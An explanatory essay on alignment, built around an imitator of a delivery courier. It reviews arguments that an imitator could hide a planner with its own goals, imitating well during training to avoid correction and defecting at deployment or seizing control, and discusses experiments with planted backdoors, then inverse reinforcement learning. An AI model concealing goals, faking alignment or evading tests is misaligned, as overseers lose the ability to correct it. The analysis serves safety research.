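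Kalai and colleagues also count declining as safe. That is often reasonable for a chatbot, but if the system driving the courier's van declines to choose an action at 50 kilometres per hour, someone else must take over the steering.

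## Whether an accurate imitator could still pursue other goals

The case for copying people depends on an imitator that matches the courier in training continuing to match the courier at work. A good record in training can't prove that it will. Two imitators could agree with the courier on every recorded decision but choose their actions differently. One works out what the courier would do and does it. The other contains a *planner*, a process that chooses actions for their effect on some goal of its own, and so far acting like the courier has served that goal best. Both would get the same score in tests on ordinary days.

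Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator could go wrong in roughly this way and cause human extinction. They rewrote all six, and some of the originals make weaker claims. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building, and the writer Gwern Branwen offered his as a plausible story, not a forecast.

### Planning copied from people

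People plan, so an accurate imitator of people must be able to reproduce planning. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point on Twitter in 2023, writing that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means has "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning" somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter's version adds a second step, in which the planning routine finds that controlling humans would best serve its ends and therefore takes control of them.

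The first step is hard to deny, but the second doesn't follow from it. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Cohen and Hutter imagine a routine that works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. When it finishes, there is a plan in the machine's memory, but nobody has sent an email. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would type. If it then acts on its prediction, it carries out a plan the person would have made, which is no worse than having the person there.

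Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an imitator will learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn roughly the process behind human decisions, but probably not exactly. In his example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the model might infer the same planning without the limit. A system imitating a courier who plans only to the end of the shift would then plan with no end date, and money and influence acquired today could be useful to it indefinitely.

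Cohen and Hutter restate the concern in terms of simplicity, noting that "achieve X" is often a shorter description than "achieve X as a human would". Suppose leaving out the human limits shortens the description by 20 bits. If the learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit, the unlimited planner begins about a million times as probable as the human one. But the data can reverse this quickly. If the courier takes an action with probability 1/2 under the human hypothesis and 1/1,000 under the unlimited planner, the odds shift toward the human hypothesis by a factor of 500. Three such decisions shift them by a factor of 125 million.

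According to Cohen and Hutter, human data are full of such decisions. If the optimal way to achieve X includes taking over the world to guarantee it, nobody has ever behaved optimally. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from an optimal planner. A learner that supposes people plan optimally in a few special contexts and like humans everywhere else needs a longer explanation, because it has to account for the whole dataset and exceptions add length. People also couldn't select a dataset of purely optimal actions, because they can't generally recognise such actions.

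A commenter on Krueger's post raised much the same objection, and argued that the learner would immediately reject the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner, because the person hasn't taken over anything. The learner might still accept the hypothesis that the person plans like a human but for a slightly wrong goal. Krueger called this a very good argument, though he hadn't decided how decisive it was. He was imagining a neural network, which may learn through sudden insights followed by corrections. It could discover planning first and the limits of human planning later, and it might be dangerous in between.

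That period matters only if the system can act during it or if developers stop training too early. A network still learning from recordings doesn't control a van yet, and unlimited planning would make its predictions worse wherever the courier was lazy or short-sighted. The risk is greater if the system learns while driving.

A smaller error would be harder to detect. A planner with ordinary abilities and a slightly longer horizon might agree with the courier about every delivery but disagree about whether to take control of the whole depot if the chance arose, and the recordings would contain little evidence of that disagreement. An error this small may not matter much, however, and one of Krueger's caveats is that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless. He also suggests that developers could restrict the family of models to exclude planning. In the comments, he extended his concern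 beyond human imitation. Supervised learning has no built-in incentive to influence the world, but depending on the task, a system trained this way may still behave as though it had one.

### A planner that decides what to think about

Yudkowsky's older argument doesn't depend on people being planners. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that even an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose which information to gather and which problem-solving strategies to use. Yudkowsky thinks any optimisation powerful enough to make these choices well is dangerous unless it shares human values.

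Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. Predicting a person well may require some part of the system to decide where to direct attention. More control over the world would help with most goals, including accurate prediction. For example, a system that could lock a courier in a room would find the courier's behavior very easy to predict.

They reply that such a planner would have no reason to think it could affect the world. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences. A simple model covers only the computation that produces the next prediction, and ends when that prediction is complete. A more complicated model also covers the effects of the planner's choices on people and objects outside the computer. Both models fit everything the planner has observed so far, because engineers build computers so that the details of a calculation don't affect anything outside the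 machine. The planner should therefore favour the simpler model, which doesn't include any people it could lock up.

Cohen and Hutter argue that planning takes a more complicated model than predicting people does, even though predicting people already takes a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer. That model gives the planner only the effects of the actions it actually takes. To choose an action, the planner also has to predict what would happen if it did something else, so it needs an extra rule that connects each possible action to the state of one particular machine and that no fact about physics supplies.

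Yudkowsky pointed out that no computer is truly isolated, since even a spinning hard drive has tiny gravitational effects on the objects around it. This doesn't defeat the reply, because effects that the planner never observes give it no evidence for the larger model. Feedback would be more of a problem, because if the system regularly retrains on recordings of a world that its own predictions have changed, a model that includes those changes may predict better than one that ignores them. The better predictions could then outweigh the model's extra complexity. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest for an imitator that learns from a fixed set of human recordings.

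### Agents inside a hypothesis

Christiano's argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and, as above, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This weighting is called the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument that many of these programs will contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the prior and will succeed.

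The agents can arise because a very short program can describe a whole universe. Xu mentions Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few rules can produce very complex patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in a universe like that and realise that someone elsewhere could be using the program that describes their universe to make predictions. They could then make its output match, say, the courier's recorded actions, so that the predictor gave the program a lot of weight. At an important moment, they would output an action the courier would never take, chosen to serve their own interests in our world.

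A straightforward program describes our physics and then specifies where the data come from, such as one camera on one van. Christiano thought that specifying this location took so many bits that a program simulating beings who imitate the data could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter call that a mistake, because the beings also have to single out the same camera, so both programs need those bits. They add that the beings must choose which world to imitate from some distribution over worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A program could draw from that distribution directly, without simulating any beings, and should be simpler. If it weren't, they say, we ought to believe that our own experiences are a broadcast from such beings.

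Cohen and Christiano had argued about this in 2021, and at one point Cohen put numbers on it:

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 bits |
| The program hasn't yet produced any output | 18 bits |
| The beings guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits |
| They decide to imitate data that matter to someone | 15 bits |
| They decide to mislead the predictor | 5 bits |
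| **Total with beings** | **96 bits** |
| **A program that selects important data directly** | **30 bits** |

On these figures, the program without beings starts with 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, times as much weight as the program with them. Observing the courier wouldn't change that ratio, since both programs make the same predictions until the beings mislead the predictor. But the estimates are little more than guesses. Cohen's range for the third row was 18 to 150 bits, and after more discussion he lowered his estimate for a version of it to 25 bits.

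Christiano disagreed with the comparison because he thought it extremely likely that a pattern an advanced civilisation could deliberately create would be easier to specify than "data that matter to someone's decisions". He also found it surprisingly pessimistic to allow 20 bits for the beings' two decisions, which means only about one civilisation in a million would try. Cohen had objected that the beings couldn't know which part of their universe the program reads out. Christiano replied that they could put messages in many likely places at once, and that a camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read from.

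*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the beings can't use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. One answer is that they don't need to, because there are usually ways to get nearly the same predictions with less computation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, whose author had earlier written a rebuttal, measures the complexity of the hypothesis as that of the simple physics of the beings' universe plus that of a pointer to the one simulation that matches ours. The total is low if the pointer is short, but Cohen and Christiano couldn't agree on whether it is.

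This poses little danger to present-day imitators. A neural network can't simulate a universe for long enough that civilisations evolve in it, so the argument applies mainly to idealised predictors, or to systems with vastly more computing power. It would help if such a system asked the human when its leading models disagreed. The same precaution would help against any hostile model that behaves normally until an emergency.

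### An imitator that plays a part

Cohen and Hutter turn a 2022 short story by Branwen into an argument. In Branwen's story, a system trained on human text comes to treat its recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. The system predicts how such a story would continue, and because the AI in that story takes over the world, the system does too.

Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately sets it up, as they say happened with ChaosGPT. Humans wrote the training text, so "a human wrote this" explains it better than "a superintelligence is acting". Even if the system continues the story, it imitates a human author, who can describe a character conquering a fictional world but doesn't know how to conquer the real one. They compare this with someone writing such a story in a document secretly connected to the internet, where the character's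 actions wouldn't take over the real world.

This reply is good for extinction but applies little to smaller harms. A human author does know how to write a threatening email or a program that deletes files, and if the document is connected to the internet, those work as well in reality as in the story. The first part of the reply is also weaker than it looks, because emergent misalignment can produce a malicious character even when no one asks for a story.

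### A planner that waits for deployment

The last of the six arguments comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Cohen and Hutter describe two networks that would fit the courier's recordings equally well. One simulates the courier and outputs the result. The other contains a planner with an unrelated goal. The planner takes into account that training adjusts the network's parameters whenever the network predicts badly, so it imitates the courier until training ends to protect its goal from such changes.

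Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter object to treating them as evidence about imitation. Hubinger, however, thinks the conclusion applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner would form the necessary beliefs, namely that it will still exist after the next adjustment or that some future network will be "it". Imitation training rewards good predictions now, and a planner could help with those without holding either belief, while treating the current computation as its whole world.

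Their other reply is that training would wear the planner away:

1. To imitate the courier, the network must contain a part that computes what the courier would do.
2. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output.
3. A fixed "yes" would do the job equally well, or as Cohen and Hutter put it, "a rock could do that".
4. The planner's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognising exceptions to the courier's habits.
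5. Training therefore gradually turns them to that use, and the planner can't prevent it, since refusing to approve would make the predictions worse and bring even larger changes.

If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect a similar result. They compare this with a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers then train it only on pictures, it will get worse at naming artists.

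A small calculation shows where the reply is strong and where it isn't. Suppose the planner approves the courier's action with probability g, and otherwise the network does something the courier never does. If the imitating part gives the recorded action probability h, the whole network gives it gh, and the training loss is

−ln(gh) = −ln g − ln h.

Networks typically compute a probability like g from an internal score z, with g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the loss with respect to z is then g − 1. At g = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, which pushes strongly towards approval, but at g = 0.999 it is only −0.001. A planner that reliably approves in training is therefore under very little direct pressure to change, and none of that pressure concerns situations that never occur in training.

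This makes the argument depend more on the fourth step. Cohen and Hutter doubt that even a superintelligence could bring all the pressure on its parameters close to zero, but approving almost every time does so in this simplified network. Training removes the planner when its parameters are needed elsewhere, and a large network with spare capacity may not need them. There is some evidence that unused behaviour can persist. The models fine-tuned on insecure code could still misbehave when triggered, even after later training on helpful conversation. That was a learned habit rather than a planner protecting itself, but it survived because the later training hardly affected it. Cohen and Hutter say that theirs isn't "a knockdown argument", and that it depends partly on how developers design the network.

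The same calculation makes it harder to explain why a planner would arise at all, since a fixed "yes" would contribute just as much to the predictions. Those who think deceptive alignment is likely have a counting argument. Training chooses among settings of the parameters, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Almost any long-term goal would give a planner a reason to imitate, so a great many settings may contain a planner. But the number of settings matters less than how likely training is to reach them, and every planner needs extra machinery to recognise when training is over.

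A penalty on computation should discourage that machinery. One participant in a related discussion expected even a slight penalty to be enough. Another answered that emulating a human brain already takes an enormous amount of computation and a planner adds little to it, so the penalty would have to be extreme, and could then make the system generalise worse.

Other kinds of training could make a planner useful. A commenter in another thread describes a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are always kind to the ghosts, then learns by reinforcement to raise its score. It will quickly stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't apply to that player, because the later training rewards planning for a goal and no longer rewards resemblance to a person.

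### Which disputes an experiment could settle

| Possible source of another goal | What the dispute mainly turns on | Could experiments settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning copied from people | Whether anything carries out a plan made for prediction | Hardly needed; it depends on how the program uses the plan |
| Human planning without its limits | Simplicity, and the order in which networks learn | Largely |
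| A planner that directs attention | Simplicity of the planner's model of its own effects | Partly, by comparing fixed recordings with feedback |
| Agents inside a hypothesis | Simplicity alone | No, not with present systems |
| A character in a story | What the training text and the prompt make likely | Largely, for harms within human ability |
| A planner that waits | What training selects for and what it leaves alone | Partly |

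Krueger's window would be fairly easy to look for. Researchers could train networks to copy a simulated courier who plans only five steps ahead, in a world where planning further ahead would work better. They could save copies of each network throughout training and test them in new situations where five-step plans and longer plans differ. If networks learn to plan too far ahead before they learn the limit, some of the saved copies will plan more than five steps ahead.

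Researchers could test the waiting planner by deliberately building one into an imitator, so that it abandons the courier's behaviour when it detects a cue that training is over. They would then continue ordinary cloning on recordings that never contain this cue. If Cohen and Hutter's reply is right, the response to the cue will fade. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether spare capacity preserves the response.

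Neither result would show how often planners arise by themselves. Finding no planners when testing ordinary imitators would be weak evidence that there are none, because a planner that can recognise a test would pass it. Researchers would have to look inside the network for a computation that distinguishes training from deployment, and they would need planted examples to check that their method can detect one.

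## Inferring goals from behaviour that contains mistakes

A system that imitates the courier also copies the misread labels, and so leaves one parcel a day at the wrong door. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can avoid this by inferring that the courier wants each parcel delivered to the address on its label, so that the system can pursue that goal without repeating the mistakes. To infer the goal, the system needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. A rough assumption is good enough for ordinary slips, but the system's estimate of how bad a rare disaster would be depends largely on the assumption.

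### How random slips wash out

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe as the most popular model of random choice in this field. It gives action a in situation s the probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum covers every available action a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best one.

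If the right door is worth 1 unit more than the wrong door, the courier picks the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^β). This happens 1 time in 100, so e^β is 99 and β is ln 99, or about 4.6 per unit.

Now take a learner that starts with two equally likely goals. The courier may want parcels to reach the address on the label, or may want them to reach the house next door. Each goal makes its preferred door 99% likely. Every parcel at the labelled address multiplies the odds on the first goal by 99, and every parcel next door divides them by 99. After n deliveries, k of them next door, the odds have changed by a factor of

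99^(n − 2k).

If the first delivery is a slip, the learner's odds are 99 to 1 for the wrong goal. After two more deliveries, both correct, the odds are 99 to 1 for the right goal. After a day with 99 correct deliveries and one slip, the odds for the right goal are 99⁹⁸ to 1, or roughly 10¹⁹⁶ to 1.

A learner that assumed perfect behaviour would have to reject both goals that evening, because under each one, something the courier did has zero probability. It could explain the day only with a goal that makes a special exception for one parcel.

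The slips cancel out because they are random. If the courier makes the same mistake at the same junction most days, the update treats it as a preference, and more data strengthens that conclusion.

The frequency of slips also shows how much the courier cares. The learner can estimate the difference in value between the two doors, multiplied by β, as ln((n − k)/k). The typical error is about 1 with 100 decisions and about 0.1 with 10,000, so the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the same rate for n recorded runs, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people err according to a model closely related to the Boltzmann model. If actions also have predictable results and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

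### What unlimited data leaves open

Some rewards produce identical behaviour, so no number of recordings can tell them apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards these are for a Boltzmann-rational person. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It replaces the reward R with

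R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and Φ assigns any number to each situation, except that it must be 0 once the run is over.

The courier's day needs no discounting, so γ = 1. Let Φ be 3 in the town centre and 0 everywhere else. The new reward adds 3 units whenever the van enters the centre and subtracts 3 whenever it leaves. The van starts and ends the day at a depot outside the centre, so these additions and subtractions cancel out on any route. The value of every action available in s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same, and so does the chance of each mistake.

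This is harmless if the system also works whole days from the depot. But if someone uses the learned reward for a half-day shift that can end anywhere, the system could finish in the town centre and keep the 3 units. It would then gain reward by driving there even with nothing to deliver.

The other source of ambiguity matters more for disasters. Behaviour depends on the average reward of an action, so it doesn't show how that average divides among the possible outcomes. Suppose speeding on a certain dry road leads to a fatal collision 1 time in a million. A penalty of 1,000,000 for the collision lowers the average reward of speeding by 1, and so does a penalty of 1 for speeding itself, whatever happens next. The courier would therefore behave identically under either reward. On ice, where the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000, the average penalty for speeding is really 1,000, but a system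 with the second reward would still count it as 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, the ambiguity allows the learned reward to give that action any value. The proof covers rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action, such as a penalty for collisions.

Recordings from more varied conditions can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, when people make random errors of this general kind, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For the courier, this would mean recording icy days as well as dry ones. Knowing the demonstrator's weaknesses is not enough to remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential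 Discounting* (2024) shows that a version of potential shaping remains even if the learner knows exactly how a person's preferences shift as rewards get closer in time.

### Why a rare disaster looks cheap

A demonstrator who never slips reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that someone who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Slips supply the missing information. In the Boltzmann model, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, so the learner can calculate the cost of a mistake from its rarity:

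cost = ln(P(right action) / P(mistake)) / β.

Suppose that at every decision the courier can do the right thing, make an ordinary mistake, or cause a disaster, for example by steering into a pedestrian. Ordinary mistakes cost 1 unit and set β at 4.6. The formula then gives these costs for a disaster, which in truth costs 1,000,000 units:

| What the learner knows | Implied cost of a disaster |
|---|---|
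| The true rate, 1 in 100 million decisions | About 4 units |
| One disaster in 100,000 recorded decisions | About 2.5 units |
| No disaster in 100,000 recorded decisions | Above about 2.3 units |
| No disaster in 1 million recorded decisions | Above about 2.8 units |

The last two rows use the rule that if an event doesn't happen in n decisions, we can be 95% confident that its chance per decision is below about 3/n. The courier makes a million decisions over a whole career.

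The implied costs are small because they depend on the logarithm of an event's probability, so an event that is ten times rarer has an implied cost only half a unit higher. If a courier who followed the formula faced a disaster costing 1,000,000 units, its probability per decision would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 2 million, and in practice it would never happen. Because the real courier's disasters do happen occasionally, the learner infers that they can't be very costly. An optimiser that used the resulting figure of 4 units would accept a fatal collision to avoid five misdelivered parcels.

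The assumption that a disaster is possible at every decision favours the learner. If a disaster were possible at only 1 decision in 1,000, the courier would cause one in 1 in 100,000 of those decisions, and the implied cost would fall from 4 units to 2.5.

More data makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. With 10,000 recorded decisions, the learner can estimate how bad an ordinary mistake is to within about 0.02 units. To estimate how bad a disaster is that precisely, it would need a million times as many decisions, and the answer would still be 4. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee of recovering the true reward doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a correct model and gives little weight to errors that hardly affect the recorded behaviour.

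If the recordings contain no disasters, the learner's estimate of how bad a disaster would be depends almost entirely on its starting beliefs. A sequence of 100,000 safe decisions is only 1.00001 times as likely if the penalty for disaster is 1,000,000 as it is if the penalty is 5. A learner that initially considers very high penalties possible will therefore continue to do so, which gives some protection if it acts cautiously when uncertain. A method that settles on a single moderate estimate loses that protection.

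The problem comes from the assumed link between how careful people are and how much harm a mistake would do. If the chance of a mistake were inversely proportional to its harm, the inferred harm of the courier's disasters, which are a million times rarer than ordinary mistakes, would be exactly 1,000,000 units. Neither this rule nor the original assumption is realistic, because accidents also depend on reaction times, brakes and other people. Skalse and colleagues give a similar warning about people who compare two recorded runs and sometimes choose the worse one. The frequency of those errors shows how much better one run is only if the errors have exactly the assumed form and the data are unlimited.

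### Learning from careful people

A person's precautions are better evidence of how much a disaster matters to them than the fact that they avoid it. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, found that IRL struggles to tell catastrophic events from mildly bad ones, because many different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, a courier who never hits anyone might regard a collision as a catastrophe or as a nuisance. They propose learning from demonstrators who are visibly careful.

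A calculation for the courier shows why this can work. Suppose that slowing down past a school costs 1 unit of time and lowers the chance of a fatal collision by 2 in a million. If a collision costs C, slowing down is worth

0.000002C − 1.

If C is 1,000,000, the expected net gain from slowing down is 1 unit, and a Boltzmann-rational courier slows down 99% of the time. If C is 4, the gain is almost exactly −1 unit, and the courier slows down only 1% of the time. The learner can tell these two values apart after seeing the courier pass the school a few times, without anyone being hurt. If the courier slows down on all of 1,000 recorded occasions, the learner gets only a lower limit on C, but that limit is about 1.1 million units instead of 2.3 units.

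The calculation requires the learner to know what the courier believes about the risk. If the courier thinks that slowing down prevents 20 collisions in a million, the same behaviour implies a cost of only 100,000, and a learner that used the true figure would put the cost ten times too high. That error is much smaller than confusing 4 with 1,000,000, and it would make the learner too cautious. But if the courier underestimated the danger, the learner would put the cost too low. The courier may instead be slowing down for a speed camera, in which case the learner would mistake fear of a fine for concern about children.

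Careful demonstrators can reveal only the dangers they know about and can guard against. A courier who has never heard of carbon monoxide might leave the engine running in a closed garage, and the recordings would make this look harmless. The learner would also have to work out which of the courier's habits are precautions and what danger each one is meant to prevent.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

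So far the learner has known roughly what kind of mistakes to expect. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, another essay by Christiano, asks how a system could learn this for itself. To isolate the question, he assumes the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this simplified problem wide open.

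Christiano argues that the error model "isn't an afterthought". Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the courier only reproduces the courier and can't do better. To outperform the courier, the system has to discard some of the courier's behaviour and keep the rest. Its model of mistakes determines which parts it discards. Predictive accuracy can't determine this, because an accurate model has to predict both parts.

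Suppose the courier leaves 1 parcel in 100 at the wrong door, and carries another 1 in 100 upstairs for customers who can't manage the stairs. The recordings don't show which customers need help, so both actions look like rare departures from the routine. If the system treats both as slips, it will deliver more accurately than the courier but leave some parcels where customers can't reach them. If it treats both as intended, it will help those customers but also repeat the courier's mistakes.

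Treating a considerate act as a slip is the worse of those two errors, because it removes something the courier values. If the system instead treats a slip as intended, it only misses an improvement, as long as it does no more than repeat the slip. A system that can't tell which it is seeing therefore has a reason to keep the behaviour. But if it always does so, it is only imitating the courier and will keep leaving about one parcel a day at the wrong door.

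Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors works in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Most of the courier's work is narrow in this sense. Everyone agrees that delivering number 16's parcel to another address is a mistake, but there is no comparable agreement about what counts as a mistake by a mayor.

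### Behaviour and simplicity can't separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which here means the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and limitation. The learner sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce that behaviour. All the following explanations predict the courier's behaviour perfectly:

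| How the courier plans | What the courier wants | What a system that optimised this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to succeed, but misreads 1 label in 100 | Parcels at the right doors | Deliver every parcel correctly |
| Does the same things whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Picks the best next action | To do exactly what the courier does | Copy the courier, slips included |
| Picks the worst next action | To avoid doing what the courier does | Anything the courier wouldn't do |
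| Tries to fail, but misreads 1 label in 100 | Parcels at the wrong doors | Misdeliver every parcel |

Unlike with potential shaping, recording the courier in more places doesn't help, because each explanation can cover every situation. The possible harm is also large without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under some reward it can't rule out. For example, if there are two doors and the system has no idea which one the courier wants, it can do no better than toss a coin.

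Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, which often resolves this kind of problem, isn't enough here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation contains enough information to generate the courier's behaviour, and a few lines of code can turn that behaviour into the second, third and fourth explanations in the table. So those three are about as simple as a correct explanation can be. The fifth is the first with two minus signs added, one for the planner and one for the reward, so it is almost as simple as the first. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

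The Boltzmann formula is a simple case of this result. It depends only on the product βQ, so reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability the same. Researchers rule out the reversed values by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value. No recording of people's behaviour could establish that assumption.

The theorem about reversed goals has a very short proof, but its practical force is limited because the minus signs that reverse a goal also lengthen the program. The usual rule halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit, so if the minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed goal starts with about 1/1,000 of the true goal's weight. More data will never shrink that fraction, but the learner would still favour the true goal.

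The second, third and fourth explanations are a greater threat if the sensible explanation is much more complex than they are. If it needs 100 more bits, it starts with only about 10⁻³⁰ of their weight. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex, based on informal evidence. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

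Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know that explanation.

### Where the missing information can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few of them, combined with plenty of data, would be enough to infer human goals.

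Asking the courier doesn't solve this problem, because an answer is also behaviour. If the courier says that the parcel belongs at number 16, the reversed explanation is that they say the opposite of what they want. We can dismiss that explanation if we assume that people usually tell the truth about simple matters. This assumption is modest for parcel labels but less reliable for people's deeper values, since their answers can change with the order of the questions.

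The process behind a decision also gives information about a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in, either because she wants his money and trusts her cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his confidence is justified. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They would need to know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

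Chan and colleagues offer a more optimistic reply. They found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour. Their simplest proof uses a choice between an action worth a positive amount v and an action worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whether v is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βv)), which is different for every v, so the frequency of mistakes reveals v. In the courier example, the same reasoning gave the loss from the slips.

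They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The learner knew the kind of irrationality and its strength. With the longest recordings, it inferred goals better from seven of the eight kinds than from perfect rationality, if the researchers chose the most informative strength for each.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, which raised the typical probability to 50%. The learner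 could therefore infer more about the goal from the short-sighted driver, even though that driver would be the worse one to copy.

These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Chan and colleagues gave the learner the planner, which it can't infer from behaviour. They add that knowing how people err is valuable in itself, beyond helping to correct for the errors. They acknowledge that using this knowledge requires a precise model of the person's irrationality, and that a wrong model can leave the learner worse off than learning nothing.

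One way to get such a model is to watch people when somebody else has set the goal. A depot could pay couriers to deliver test parcels to known addresses, count their errors under different kinds of pressure, and apply the resulting model to their ordinary rounds. This assumes that the couriers want the payment and make the same kinds of errors when nobody is testing them. Both assumptions are plausible for misread labels. The depot can't test for fatal collisions, so it would have to extrapolate from small mistakes to large ones, using a rule like the one that put the harm of a disaster at 4 units.

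## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

No assumption about how couriers make mistakes will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. In practice, it matters more whether a nearly correct behavioural model gives a nearly correct reward. Two groups have proved theorems about this and reached very different conclusions.

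### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) represents a reward as a list of numbers, θ, such as the weights on speed and safety. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its behavioural model. The paper measures the model's error as the KL divergence from the person's real behaviour to the behaviour the model predicts, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the learner's θ and the true one.

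Their Theorem 2 applies when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. For any behavioural model and any set of recordings, they construct a demonstrator who badly misleads the learner despite differing from the model by as little as we like, in every situation and under every reward. The construction works for any true reward, including the one furthest from the learner's estimate.

Suppose the recordings show the courier steering at exactly 12 degrees, and that under one particular reward, and no other, the courier strongly favours angles within a billionth of a degree of 12. The range is so narrow that the courier would still almost never steer within it, so the KL divergence stays tiny. But a learner whose model includes this habit would treat the angle as overwhelming evidence for that reward, while a learner whose model omits it would treat the turn as ordinary and may infer the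 opposite.

Hong and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to happen in practice. The bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions while leaving almost identical actions improbable, and recordings from another day would almost certainly not show it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable bias, but we can learn little from it about the biases people have.

### When a small modelling error stays small

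Theorem 3 is the good news. If both the person's behaviour and the model are *strongly log-concave*, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person visits and c is a positive constant.

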